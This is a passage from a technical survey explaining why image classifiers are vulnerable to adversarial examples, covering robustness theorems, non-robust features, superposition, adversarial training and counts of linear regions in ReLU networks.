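Fawzi and colleagues also measured how much of real networks' vulnerability their theorem explains. They trained a generator with k = 100 on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. The theorem then implies that, for any classifier, at least a quarter of the images have a label-changing perturbation no longer than 10% of the length of a typical image. In practice, for a quarter of the images, a perturbation of 0.02% was enough to change the label given by an accurate standard network, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained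 one. These perturbations are about 500 and 50 times smaller than the theorem's limit. On photographs of house numbers, the limit was 36% and the most robust network's figure was 1.4%. The limits may be too high, since Fawzi and colleagues regard their smoothness estimate as conservative, but as they stand they leave a lot of room for more robust classifiers.

### Does dimension matter by itself?

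Shafahi and colleagues show that extra pixels do not make images easier to attack if they add no information. The theorem for the cube seems to predict otherwise, because the same ε becomes smaller relative to a larger image. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the L2 distance between any two digits by b. They prove that every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable at a budget ε with a given probability if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable at bε with the same probability. The density U_c rises just fast enough to cancel the effect of the added dimensions.

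On enlarged digits, ordinary networks became much easier to fool as resolution increased. After adversarial training, however, the perturbation budget at which networks failed doubled each time the image's side length doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifiers. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiment on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, stronger adversarial training likewise weakened the dependence on resolution. The ordinary networks' extra vulnerability on enlarged digits came from their training, since a classifier could have averaged each block of pixels and done as well as on the original images.

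Shafahi and colleagues compared data of different complexity at about the same dimension, using digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 coordinates) and CIFAR-10 images (3,072 coordinates), each with ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute at least part of the difference to the data, because photographs vary in more ways than digits and so have a lower probability density. That fits their theorem, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of density, because nobody knows how to measure it for natural images and CIFAR-10 is also harder to classify. They conclude that the question of inevitability is ill-posed without specifying the data, the maximum perturbation size and the norm used to measure it.

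### Thin data in a large space

Most of the space around natural images contains no natural images. The data are usually described as lying on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with k dimensions inside the d-dimensional input space, where k is much smaller than d. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the codimension, d − k, is a key source of adversarial examples. A sheet of paper in a room has codimension 1, so a point can leave it in only one direction, up or down. A point can leave a two-dimensional sheet in a 3,072-dimensional space in 3,070 independent directions, and the training data contain no examples along any of them.

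Gilmer and colleagues' spheres have codimension 1, and the errors were on the data surface. In high codimension, a classifier can label every point on the surface correctly and still misclassify points just off it. To be robust at a budget ε, it has to label every point within ε of the surface correctly. These points form a d-dimensional tube, even when the surface has far fewer dimensions.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that balls around the training points can cover very little of the tube in high dimensions. Suppose a flat 20 by 20 sheet has a grid of 200 training points, spaced so that balls of radius 1 around them cover the whole sheet. Their formula implies that these balls cover at most about 3% of the tube of radius 1 around the sheet in 100 dimensions, and at most 0.1% in 3,072 dimensions. This is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional tube is close to its outer edge,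 and a point almost one unit above the sheet is inside a ball only if it is almost directly over a training point. A training method that guarantees correct labels only in balls around the training points therefore guarantees them in very little of the tube.

Errors in the rest of the tube can still be avoided. If the classes lie on separate surfaces, the boundary halfway between them is correct at every budget smaller than its distance from the data. A simple method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, can also find a robust boundary. It gives each input the label of the closest training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that it is correct everywhere in the tube if every point on the surfaces has a training point within 2(r − ε), where r is the distance from the data to the halfway boundary. The number of training points needed depends on k, not on d.

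However, the number of training points needed grows exponentially with k. If natural images varied in 100 independent ways, halving the distance between training points would multiply the number needed by 2^100. The theorem shows that a large input space alone does not make robustness impossible, but it offers no practical way to build a robust classifier of photographs.

The halfway boundary also depends on the norm used to measure distance. For two concentric spheres in d dimensions, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that the boundary halfway between them in L∞ comes within an L2 distance of the inner sphere that shrinks as 1/√d, so no single boundary is the most robust in both norms. A network trained to resist L∞ attacks may do so well but still misclassify inputs after small L2 changes.

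### Results that fix the network

Some theorems make assumptions about the network but none about natural images. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a small step from any non-zero input usually flips the sign of a random ReLU network's output, however the data are distributed. But a network with random weights has not learned a task, so neither sign is an error. The theorem shows that this sensitivity is present before training begins. Bartlett and colleagues also cite Bubeck and Sellke's result that networks fitted to random data must have large Lipschitz constants if they have only slightly more parameters than the fit requires. They note that this result alone cannot explain why adversarial examples are so common or so easy to find, because a large Lipschitz constant may reflect steep slopes in only a few places.

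Bastounis and colleagues describe another group of results, which show that for a given network architecture, one can construct training and test data on which the network cannot be both accurate and stable. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić proved one such theorem, in which a larger network can classify the same data accurately and stably. The instability there comes from a mismatch between the data and the size of the network, not from the input space. The theorem shows that accurate training on a fixed architecture can force instability, but because the data are constructed for the purpose, it does not show that this happens with photographs.

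### The comparison with human vision

People also recognise the objects in these images, and they usually see no difference between an image and its adversarial copy. A theorem that applied to every classifier of natural images would also apply to people. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if a smooth generator with many latent variables produces natural images, then for any classification task there must be small changes that make a person switch answers. If human vision resists all such changes, natural images do not come from a generator of that kind.

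Fawzi and colleagues do not claim to know which is true. With k = 100 there is no conflict, because human vision can satisfy limits as large as 10% and 36%. A conflict might appear if more complex images needed a much larger k. One way to avoid it is to give up smoothness, for example by using a separate generator for each class, so that no gradual change in the hidden numbers turns a cat into a truck. Another is to question whether people are as robust as they seem. Fawzi and colleagues say many papers on robustness implicitly assume that people are, and they point to one work as a possible exception. Their argument is conditional, so it isn't evidence that small changes mislead people.

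The size of a change is also a poor measure of what people see. The theorems limit the change's length in some norm, and Fawzi and colleagues leave open how to prove a limit in terms of human perception. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an image with every value at 0.5 has an L2 length of about 28. A change 10% as long, or 2.8, is more than five times the usual L2 budget and could visibly alter what the picture shows, in which case a person who gave a different answer might well be right.

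None of these theorems rules out a robust classifier of natural images at the much smaller perturbation budgets where standard networks fail. The evidence that standard networks have errors close to almost every photograph comes from attacks that find such errors in individual networks. If people classify images correctly under every perturbation within these budgets, then human vision is a robust classifier. That would refute the strong form of premise 1, but it wouldn't show how to train a network to match human vision.

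## What training does to the boundary, and how far it can be corrected

Human vision suggests that a robust classifier of photographs exists, but ordinary training does not find one. Training lowers the average loss only on the training images, so many boundaries fit the data equally well, some far from the images and some very close. The boundary a network learns depends on the patterns in the data and on the training procedure.

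### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to faint patterns in the data. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has changed every image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. The paper calls useful features that fail this test non-robust. The training loss rewards a feature only for being useful, so a network may rely on non-robust features as much as on robust ones, such as the shape of an ear.

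Suppose each input has one strong coordinate, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and 3,072 weak coordinates, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 0.05 times the label. A single weak coordinate gives the right label only 52% of the time, but the average of all of them is right 99.7% of the time, so a network trained only for accuracy will use them. An attacker who may move each coordinate by 0.1 can shift the mean of every weak coordinate to −0.05 times the label, and their average is then right only 0.3% of the time. The same attack moves the strong coordinate from 1 to 0.9, so it is still right 95% of the time.

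To find out whether photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the non-robust features matched the labels. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a target class at random and used a gradient attack to add a small perturbation that made a standard network assign the image to that class. They then labelled the altered image with the target class. To a person the new set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships marked as frogs. A new network trained on this set gave the true label for 63.3% of unaltered test images, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing.

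One objection is that the perturbations might contain traces of visible features of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Goh, who found that such traces could account for a small amount of accuracy. In a second version of the experiment, they chose the target according to the true class, so that every dog image, for example, had cat as its target. A network that learned from the visible content of these images would call real dogs cats and fail the test. The new network still got 43.7% right. On a restricted version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the second. The fragile patterns therefore hold for new photographs, and networks learn them even when more visible features are available.

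They also tried to remove these patterns. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced almost the same response in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a network with good standard and robust accuracy on the original test set. This result is less certain, because testing with attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites later work in which networks trained on "robust features" were still highly fragile under stronger attacks. The experiment with the wrong labels avoids this problem because it measured ordinary accuracy.

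Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples come from such features. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed some that do not. A network trained on those examples did not learn to classify real images, and the examples did not fool other networks.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to fragile patterns in the data. If they are right, networks trained separately will learn many of the same patterns, and a perturbation that reverses one will mislead every network that learned it. The researchers trained five network designs on wrongly labelled images they had made by attacking a network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also, after ordinary training, fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs is a small sample, but the result suggests that the shared perturbations in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem about transfer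 might be ones that reverse these patterns.

### Features that share neurons

More recent work looks for the weakness in how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if it gives them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, and the layer's activity h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Reading off feature j then gives

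vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

The sum is interference from the other features, and it is usually small because few features are active in an ordinary image. An attacker can slightly activate many features, each with the sign that pushes the sum in the same direction, so that their effects add up as small changes to many coordinates do in a linear classifier.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an artificial task. Each input lists evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so it can be recomputed after any change to the input. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer of only m numbers. With k = 90 and m = 30, the perturbations found by projected gradient descent had an average cosine of 0.92 with the best perturbation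 calculated from the overlaps. When m equalled k, each class had its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any limit on perturbation size that was tried, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct label.

The same task shows in more detail when attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent of one another, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When correlations in the data linked the classes in a ring, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. This is compatible with the account by Ilyas and colleagues, since the data again determine what the networks have in common.

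Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to pack in more of them, and vulnerability generally rose as they did. Adversarial training reduced this packing, which is called superposition. In ResNet18, an ImageNet network, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody had a way to change superposition directly in a real network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activity down into separate features, and found that these reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but the experiment can't show that superposition makes real networks fragile.

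Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. When the ten CIFAR-10 classes had to share two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of the other eight classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Strong weight decay, which keeps weights small, had a similar effect without a narrow layer because it left the network using only about six dimensions. These correlations measure how well overlap predicts the pattern of an attack's effects, not how small a successful attack can be. Overlap therefore explains that pattern well in heavily compressed networks and less well in others. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and they leave most of the work on earlier layers to future research.

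Gao and colleagues instead attribute adversarial examples to the features that a network leaves out. In their simplest theorem, each of d random points in d dimensions is its own class, and the network must output exactly 1 for a point's own class and 0 for every other. In a linear network, the weights for one class must then be perpendicular to all the other d − 1 points, which leaves a single direction. For d = 3,072, each point has a length of about 55, but its component along that direction is only about 1. An attacker can flip the label by changing little more than that component. A classifier that picks the nearest training point uses every direction and withstands any change up to a length of about 39. Photographs are not random points, and real networks rarely meet such an exact condition, but the example shows that requiring a particular fit to the training data can by itself put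 the boundary very close to the training points.

### When training passes over a robust network

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove that training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one of the same kind exists. They consider two-layer ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. The training points lie at distance √d from the origin and are nearly perpendicular to one another. It is easy to build a robust network for these points by giving each one its own neuron, which is on near that point and off at all the others. The smallest input change that flips the predicted class is then proportional to √d, as is the distance between points.

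For training, they use gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems show that once gradient flow has made the loss low enough, the weights θ head towards a solution of the following problem (strictly, a point that meets the first-order conditions for a solution):

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point xᵢ

where f is the network's output. Training thus tends towards small weights that still give every point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier this also maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest point, because the distance is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. Vardi and colleagues show that this connection breaks down with two layers. Under their conditions, a single vector z fools every network that satisfies the first-order conditions:

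z = η·Σ yᵢxᵢ

Here η is a positive number that makes z short. Subtracting z from any training point of the positive class flips its predicted label, and so does adding z to any training point of the negative class. If the classes are balanced, the length of z is at most of order √(d/m). When the points are exactly perpendicular and d = 3,072, the theorem covers up to 1,024 of them. With that many points, the bound on z's length is about 1.7, ignoring constant factors. By comparison, any two points are 78 apart, and the robust network withstands changes of almost 14. Since z depends only on the data, it works on every such network regardless of width or starting weights, which is an extreme case of transfer.

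The theorem applies only up to a limited number of training points and does not cover test points. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation still flipped almost every label even with far more training points than dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions for data that form clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. The network that gradient flow finds has a low test error, but a change much smaller than the distance between clusters flips the label of a typical test point. Another two-layer network would resist all changes up to a fixed fraction of that distance.

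In these cases the problem is the training procedure, because the data allow a robust boundary and the network can represent one. This is a precise version of premise 2, the claim that designers cannot rely on training to put the boundary where they want it. But the proofs cover only shallow networks, well-separated data and the ordinary loss, which designers can change.

### Training on attacked images

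Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the highest loss anywhere within the budget. The weights are chosen to

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where J is the loss, as before. Neither the minimum nor the maximum can be found exactly, so training alternates between them:

1. Take a small batch of training images and hold the weights fixed.
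2. Run several steps of projected gradient descent on each image to find a perturbation that gives a high loss.
3. Compute how the loss on the attacked images depends on the weights, and change the weights slightly to lower it.
4. Take the next batch and attack it from scratch, because the weights have changed.

If the boundary cuts through the ball around a training image, the attack tends to find a point on the wrong side, and the weight update pushes the boundary away from the image. With ten attack steps, each update needs eleven gradient calculations instead of one. A weak attack underestimates the maximum loss within the ball, so a network can learn to resist that attack and still fail against a better one, as happened to many published defences.

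Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect of adversarial training on a simple classifier for two normally distributed classes. After ordinary training, the classifier measures distance relative to the spread of the data, so a tiny change counts as large if it lies in a direction in which the data hardly vary. Adversarial training with an L2 budget blends this measure with ordinary straight-line distance, which counts for more as the budget grows. The classifier becomes less sensitive to changes in such low-variation directions, even though they are useful for classification.

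TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty when the network's predictions for an image and its attacked copy differ. Salvatore and colleagues describe adversarial training as the dominant defence and note that the best results come from adding synthetic training images made by diffusion models, the type of network used in many image generators.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly. At the L∞ budget of 8/255, a 2020 network by Wu and colleagues reaches 60.04%, and a 2023 network by Peng and colleagues, trained with 50 million synthetic images, reaches 71.07%. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images, and used the results to train a network that reached about 74%. From their scaling laws, they predicted that robust accuracy would grow slowly and level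 off near 90%. They estimated that human accuracy on attacked images would also level off near 90%, because some attacks within the budget had changed what the picture showed. If so, the usual assumption that the correct label never changes within the budget is false for some CIFAR-10 images, and 100% is the wrong target. On ImageNet, where the usual L∞ budget is 4/255, a 2023 network by Liu and colleagues reached just under 60%.

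The true figures may be lower, but a rise from 0% to over 70% shows that training can move the boundary away from most test images. After training, about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images still have a known error within a range of changes that people barely notice.

### The price in accuracy, data and size

Tsipras and colleagues argued that robustness can conflict with ordinary accuracy. In the example with one strong and 3,072 weak coordinates, any classifier that is right much more than 95% of the time has to rely on the weak coordinates, and an attacker can reverse all of them. However, Ilyas and colleagues describe very similar data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training on those data still produces a fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds the robust one. The conflict thus depends on whether the data contain a robust feature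 as informative as the fragile ones. The success of human vision suggests that photographs do. On CIFAR-10, the remaining loss of accuracy is small. The robust network by Peng and colleagues labels 93.27% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 94.78% for the standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined. However, the robust network had the advantage of far more training images.

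Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require more data. Salvatore and colleagues report that in Schmidt's model, where the data follow normal distributions in d dimensions, the number of examples needed for robust classification grows at least as fast as √d. For d = 3,072 that is a factor of about 55, ignoring constants, which would raise CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to 2.8 million. But the theorem applies to that model, and the structure of photographs may reduce or increase the number needed. The benefit of synthetic images also complicates the claim that robustness requires more data. A generator trained only on the original 50,000 photographs cannot supply new information about real cats and trucks. If its images make a network more robust, part of the problem was that training did not extract all the information in the original images.

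A network may need only about n parameters (adjustable constants) to fit n points with some noise in their labels. Bubeck and Sellke proved that it needs about n × d, where d is the number of input dimensions, to fit them smoothly, meaning with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d. For CIFAR-10 this is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million parameters. With p parameters, the Lipschitz constant has to be at least of the order of √(nd/p), so a network with a quarter of the required parameters needs a constant only about twice as large, which is a mild penalty compared with the fragility of standard networks.

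The figure of 154 million also depends on the data spreading through all 3,072 dimensions. If the requirement depends instead on the number of ways the images vary, and that number is about 20, it falls to one million parameters, which many networks exceed. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a large network will be smooth. Frei and colleagues prove their result for networks of any width, so even a network with far more parameters than training points can end up fragile.

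### The images a network is sure about

Adversarial training deals with the inputs close to training images. Salvatore and colleagues examined what networks do in the rest of the input space. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class with high confidence:

{ x in the input cube : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c. To sample this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise and compute the gradient of log p(c | x). They take a step in that direction, reset any colour value that has left the range from 0 to 1, and repeat until the probability exceeds 0.9. This is much like an ordinary gradient attack, but it starts from noise and has no budget.

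They estimate the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over the available directions. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along their D principal directions, it is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

This equals 1 if all the variation is along one line and D if the variation is the same in every direction. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a set of dimension d, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d), so the two distances are almost equal when d is large. This method underestimates large dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous.

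For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, while for real photographs of one class it was about 10. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, with a confidence threshold of 0.8, the participation ratio for a standard network was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. For CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, the ratio was above 135,000 both for images matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" and for images matched to a string of meaningless letters. The samples all looked like noise.

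Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that a network's "cat" set extends in so many directions that every picture of something else is close to it. If so, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets that lie further from other points. They compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found both trends, although nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension. For the most robust networks, the dimension was about 250 by participation ratio and about 150 by the neighbour estimate. The squared distance from a noise image to the set rose from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional.

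In the network by Peng and colleagues, the participation ratio was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and samples from these classes looked like the animals. Samples from nearly all the higher-dimensional sets still looked like noise. Even in the robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness cannot be achieved without reducing these dimensions. Their measurements support a weaker claim, partly because the search starts from uniform noise, which varies equally in every direction. A million images of pure noise, the number of samples used for CIFAR-10, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because of sampling error. The 3,060 measured for the standard network is therefore what one would expect if the search barely moved its starting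 images, and the near-zero distances suggest that it did. So the result shows that a small change to almost any noise image is enough for the network to classify it confidently as a cat. This fragility is striking, but it is the problem that needed explaining. The link between dimension and distance is also partly a product of the method, since a search that moves images less preserves more of the noise's spread. The researchers did repeat the distance measurement for one class, starting from photographs, and the results closely matched those from noise.

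A high dimension does not imply a large volume either. A cube with sides half as long as the input cube has full dimension but almost none of the volume. The sets for the ten classes cannot each fill most of the input cube, because no input can give two classes a probability above 0.9. Concentration of measure can still bring a set with a tenth of the volume close to almost every point, but that closeness depends on the set's volume and position and does not follow from its dimension alone. Strictly speaking, the set of images that people recognise as cats also has full dimension, because a person still sees a cat after a tiny change to any of the 3,072 values.

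Salvatore and colleagues model the set as a randomly placed ellipsoid to relate its dimension to its distance from a random point. The expected squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises to 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, or 14 times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. The model correctly predicts that distance falls as dimension rises, but it does not explain why real adversarial changes are so small.

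The fixed threshold of 0.9 makes the comparison between networks harder to interpret. Standard networks often give the correct class of a test image a confidence of at least 95%, but robust networks typically give it only 60% to 70%. For a robust network, the set therefore excludes the typical photograph, and the search has to go further to reach the set. Some of the fall in dimension may reflect this lower confidence, and a threshold adjusted to each network's confidence on photographs would help to show how much. The search also failed for one class in each of two recent robust networks, including one by Bartoldson and colleagues. The study left out networks whose gradients are hard to follow.

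Even a perfect correlation across 18 networks would not establish the cause. Adversarial training changes a network's gradients and confidence along with the dimension of these sets, and any of these changes might be a by-product of the others. A better test would be to train a network to shrink the sets without using any attacked images, then check whether its robust accuracy rose. One of the 18 networks already counts against the strict claim. Its robust accuracy is 43.21%, yet its participation ratio for frogs is 3,016, so a network can gain considerable robustness while keeping nearly the full dimension. The samples do show that even networks with high robust accuracy can assign an image of noise to a familiar class with more than 90% confidence.

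### Changes that training did not include

The noise images are an extreme case of a general limit. The loss in adversarial training is a maximum over only the perturbations the designer has chosen, so it does not depend on the network's answers to any others. Protection against one kind of change can therefore leave a network open to another. For example, training on either the usual L2 set or the usual L∞ set leaves out part of the other. The L2 budget allows a single colour value to change by 16 times the L∞ limit, while changing every value by the L∞ limit produces more than three times the L2 length allowed.

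Some changes that people hardly notice are far outside both sets. Moving a picture one pixel to the side, for example, can change every value along a sharp black-and-white edge by the full range. Engstrom and colleagues fooled image classifiers with rotations and shifts alone. Designers can add such changes to the maximum, but they have to think of each one beforehand and have an attack that searches it well. Ilyas and colleagues describe robustness as a human preference that designers must build into training, because the data do not supply it. Adversarial training can move the boundary for changes that someone can specify and search, but nobody has specified all the changes that leave the subject of a picture the same.

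## How many regions a network divides its inputs into

Premise 3 of the argument is that a trained ReLU network has too many linear regions for designers to inspect one at a time. Otherwise, designers could try this inspection if they can't rely on training to put the boundary in the right place.

### What counts as a region

Suppose a network has a single input x and two neurons, which output max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1). Its score is the first output, minus twice the second, minus 0.5. The network classifies x as "apple" if the score is zero or more and "pear" otherwise. As x increases, the score stays at −0.5 until x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 1, and keeps falling after that.

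An activation pattern is a list of which neurons are on and which are off. Both neurons are off up to x = 0, only the first is on from there to x = 1, and both are on beyond that, so three of the four conceivable patterns occur. No input turns on only the second neuron. The network also has three linear regions, if each is taken to be connected and as large as possible. The "apple" decision region is the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, and the "pear" region has two pieces, one on each side of it. If the network gave the second neuron a weight of zero, three activation patterns would still occur, but there would be only two linear regions, and the "pear" region would be in one piece.

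Researchers have often used "activation region" and "linear region" interchangeably. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in common use that are not equivalent, and they trace some confusion and minor errors in earlier work to the differences. Two definitions count activation patterns. One includes every pattern that occurs, and the other includes only those whose inputs fill a full-dimensional part of the space. The other four depend only on the function the network computes. They differ over whether a region must be convex (contain the straight line between any two of its points), whether it must be connected, and whether it includes its edges. The six counts always fall in the same order, with activation patterns the most numerous. One small network in the paper, with two inputs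 and six neurons, has eight activation patterns, four convex regions and three regions under the loosest definition.

For most purposes, it makes little difference whether we count activation patterns or linear regions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that for almost any weights, most activation patterns belong to different linear regions, so the two counts are usually similar. The number of pieces in the decision regions can be tiny even when both of these counts are enormous.

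### One layer of neurons

A neuron in the first layer switches on where the weighted sum of its inputs becomes positive. With two inputs, the switch happens along a line, and with d inputs, along a hyperplane, which is a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions. In a network with one hidden layer, each activation pattern corresponds to one of the pieces that these hyperplanes cut the input space into.

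Suppose m − 1 lines are drawn on a plane, and we add another that is parallel to none of them and avoids the points where they cross. The new line meets the others at m − 1 points, which divide it into m stretches. Each stretch cuts one existing region in two, so the m-th line adds m regions. The plane starts as one region, so 100 lines drawn this way divide it into 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions.

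The same reasoning works in d dimensions. Let r(m, d) be the number of regions that m hyperplanes produce. The m − 1 older hyperplanes divide the new one, which is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, into r(m − 1, d − 1) parts, and each part cuts one region in two. Therefore

r(m, d) = r(m − 1, d) + r(m − 1, d − 1)

This is the addition rule of Pascal's triangle. With no hyperplanes, or in a space of no dimensions, there is one region, and the solution is

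r(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this count from a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky. It is the maximum for one layer, but randomly chosen weights reach it as well, because only parallel hyperplanes or coincidences in the way they cross reduce the number. For 100 neurons it gives:

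| Input dimension d | Regions for one layer of 100 neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 10 | about 1.9 × 10^13 |
| 50 | about 6.8 × 10^29 |
| 100 or more | 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Once a network has at least as many inputs as neurons, every combination of neurons being on or off occurs somewhere in the input space, and adding more inputs creates no more regions. Even a very small network of 100 neurons then has 2^100 regions, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

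### Folding in deeper networks

A neuron in the second layer takes the first layer's outputs as its inputs. Its switching surface is flat within each first-layer region but can bend at the boundaries between regions, so it may cut the input space in more places than a single hyperplane could. Montúfar and colleagues exploit this by choosing weights that fold the input space.

Four neurons receive one coordinate x, which runs from 0 to 4, and output max(0, x), max(0, 2(x − 1)), max(0, 2(x − 2)) and max(0, 2(x − 3)). The first output minus the second plus the third minus the fourth rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, then rises and falls once more. This combination maps four intervals of length one onto the same interval, like a paper strip folded at 1, 2 and 3. Whatever the next layer does between 0 and 1 therefore happens four times in the original input.

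In a network with two inputs and three layers of eight neurons, the first layer can use four neurons to fold each coordinate, so that 16 squares of the input plane land on top of one another. The second layer folds the result again, which makes 256 squares. The third layer divides the folded plane with eight lines into 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 regions. Unfolding the plane copies those 37 regions into each of the 256 squares, for a total of 9,472. A single layer with the same 24 neurons can produce at most 301 regions.

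For L layers of n neurons each and d inputs, with n at least d, Montúfar and colleagues prove in this way that the largest possible number of linear regions is at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L − 1)) × [ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) ]

where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, found a slightly better way to fold and also proved an upper bound. For three layers of eight neurons and two inputs, their formulas put the maximum between 23,125 and 50,653.

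### What the maximum grows with

The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth if the width and the input dimension stay fixed and each layer has at least twice as many neurons as there are inputs. This is because each additional layer in the folding construction multiplies the number of regions by ⌊n/d⌋^d, which is 16 in the example. If the depth and the input dimension stay fixed instead, the maximum grows only as a power of the width.

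Doubling the example's 24 neurons shows the difference between adding width and adding depth. Three layers of 16 have 609 parameters, counting the constants and a single output, and can produce at most about 2.6 million regions, according to Serra and colleagues' upper bound. Six layers of eight have only 393 parameters, but folding produces at least 38.8 million regions. So the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of parameters when the designer adds layers, but not when the designer widens a fixed number of layers in a network with few inputs.

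Serra and colleagues show that if a ReLU network's input dimension is at least a third of the width of each layer, the maximum number of regions grows at least as fast as 2^(2n/3), where n is the total number of neurons. Growth is then exponential in n, whether the neurons are in many layers or few. Images have enough inputs for wide layers to meet this condition, and with CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates each layer can have up to 9,216 neurons. The maximum cannot exceed 2^n, the number of conceivable activation patterns.

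Depth can even lower the maximum number of regions. Serra and colleagues prove that if a network has at least as many inputs as neurons in total, a single layer can produce more regions than the same number of neurons split into several equal layers. With 24 inputs, one layer of 24 neurons can produce 2^24 regions, about 16.8 million, while their upper bound for three layers of eight is about 5.9 million. This happens because in a part of the input space where only three neurons of a layer are on, the layer passes on only three numbers that vary, so later layers can divide that part along at most three dimensions.

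### How many regions networks usually have

All these maxima depend on carefully chosen weights. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) takes an extreme example from Telgarsky, a network with one input whose output is a regular zigzag with 2^n teeth. It needs only 3n + 4 neurons, so 34 neurons can produce 1,024 teeth. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and constants of such a network destroyed most of the teeth. Montúfar and colleagues had earlier pointed out that a sufficiently small change to the weights never removes a region, so networks with slightly different weights also have extreme counts. They accepted, though, that the chance of finding such a network at random might be very small.

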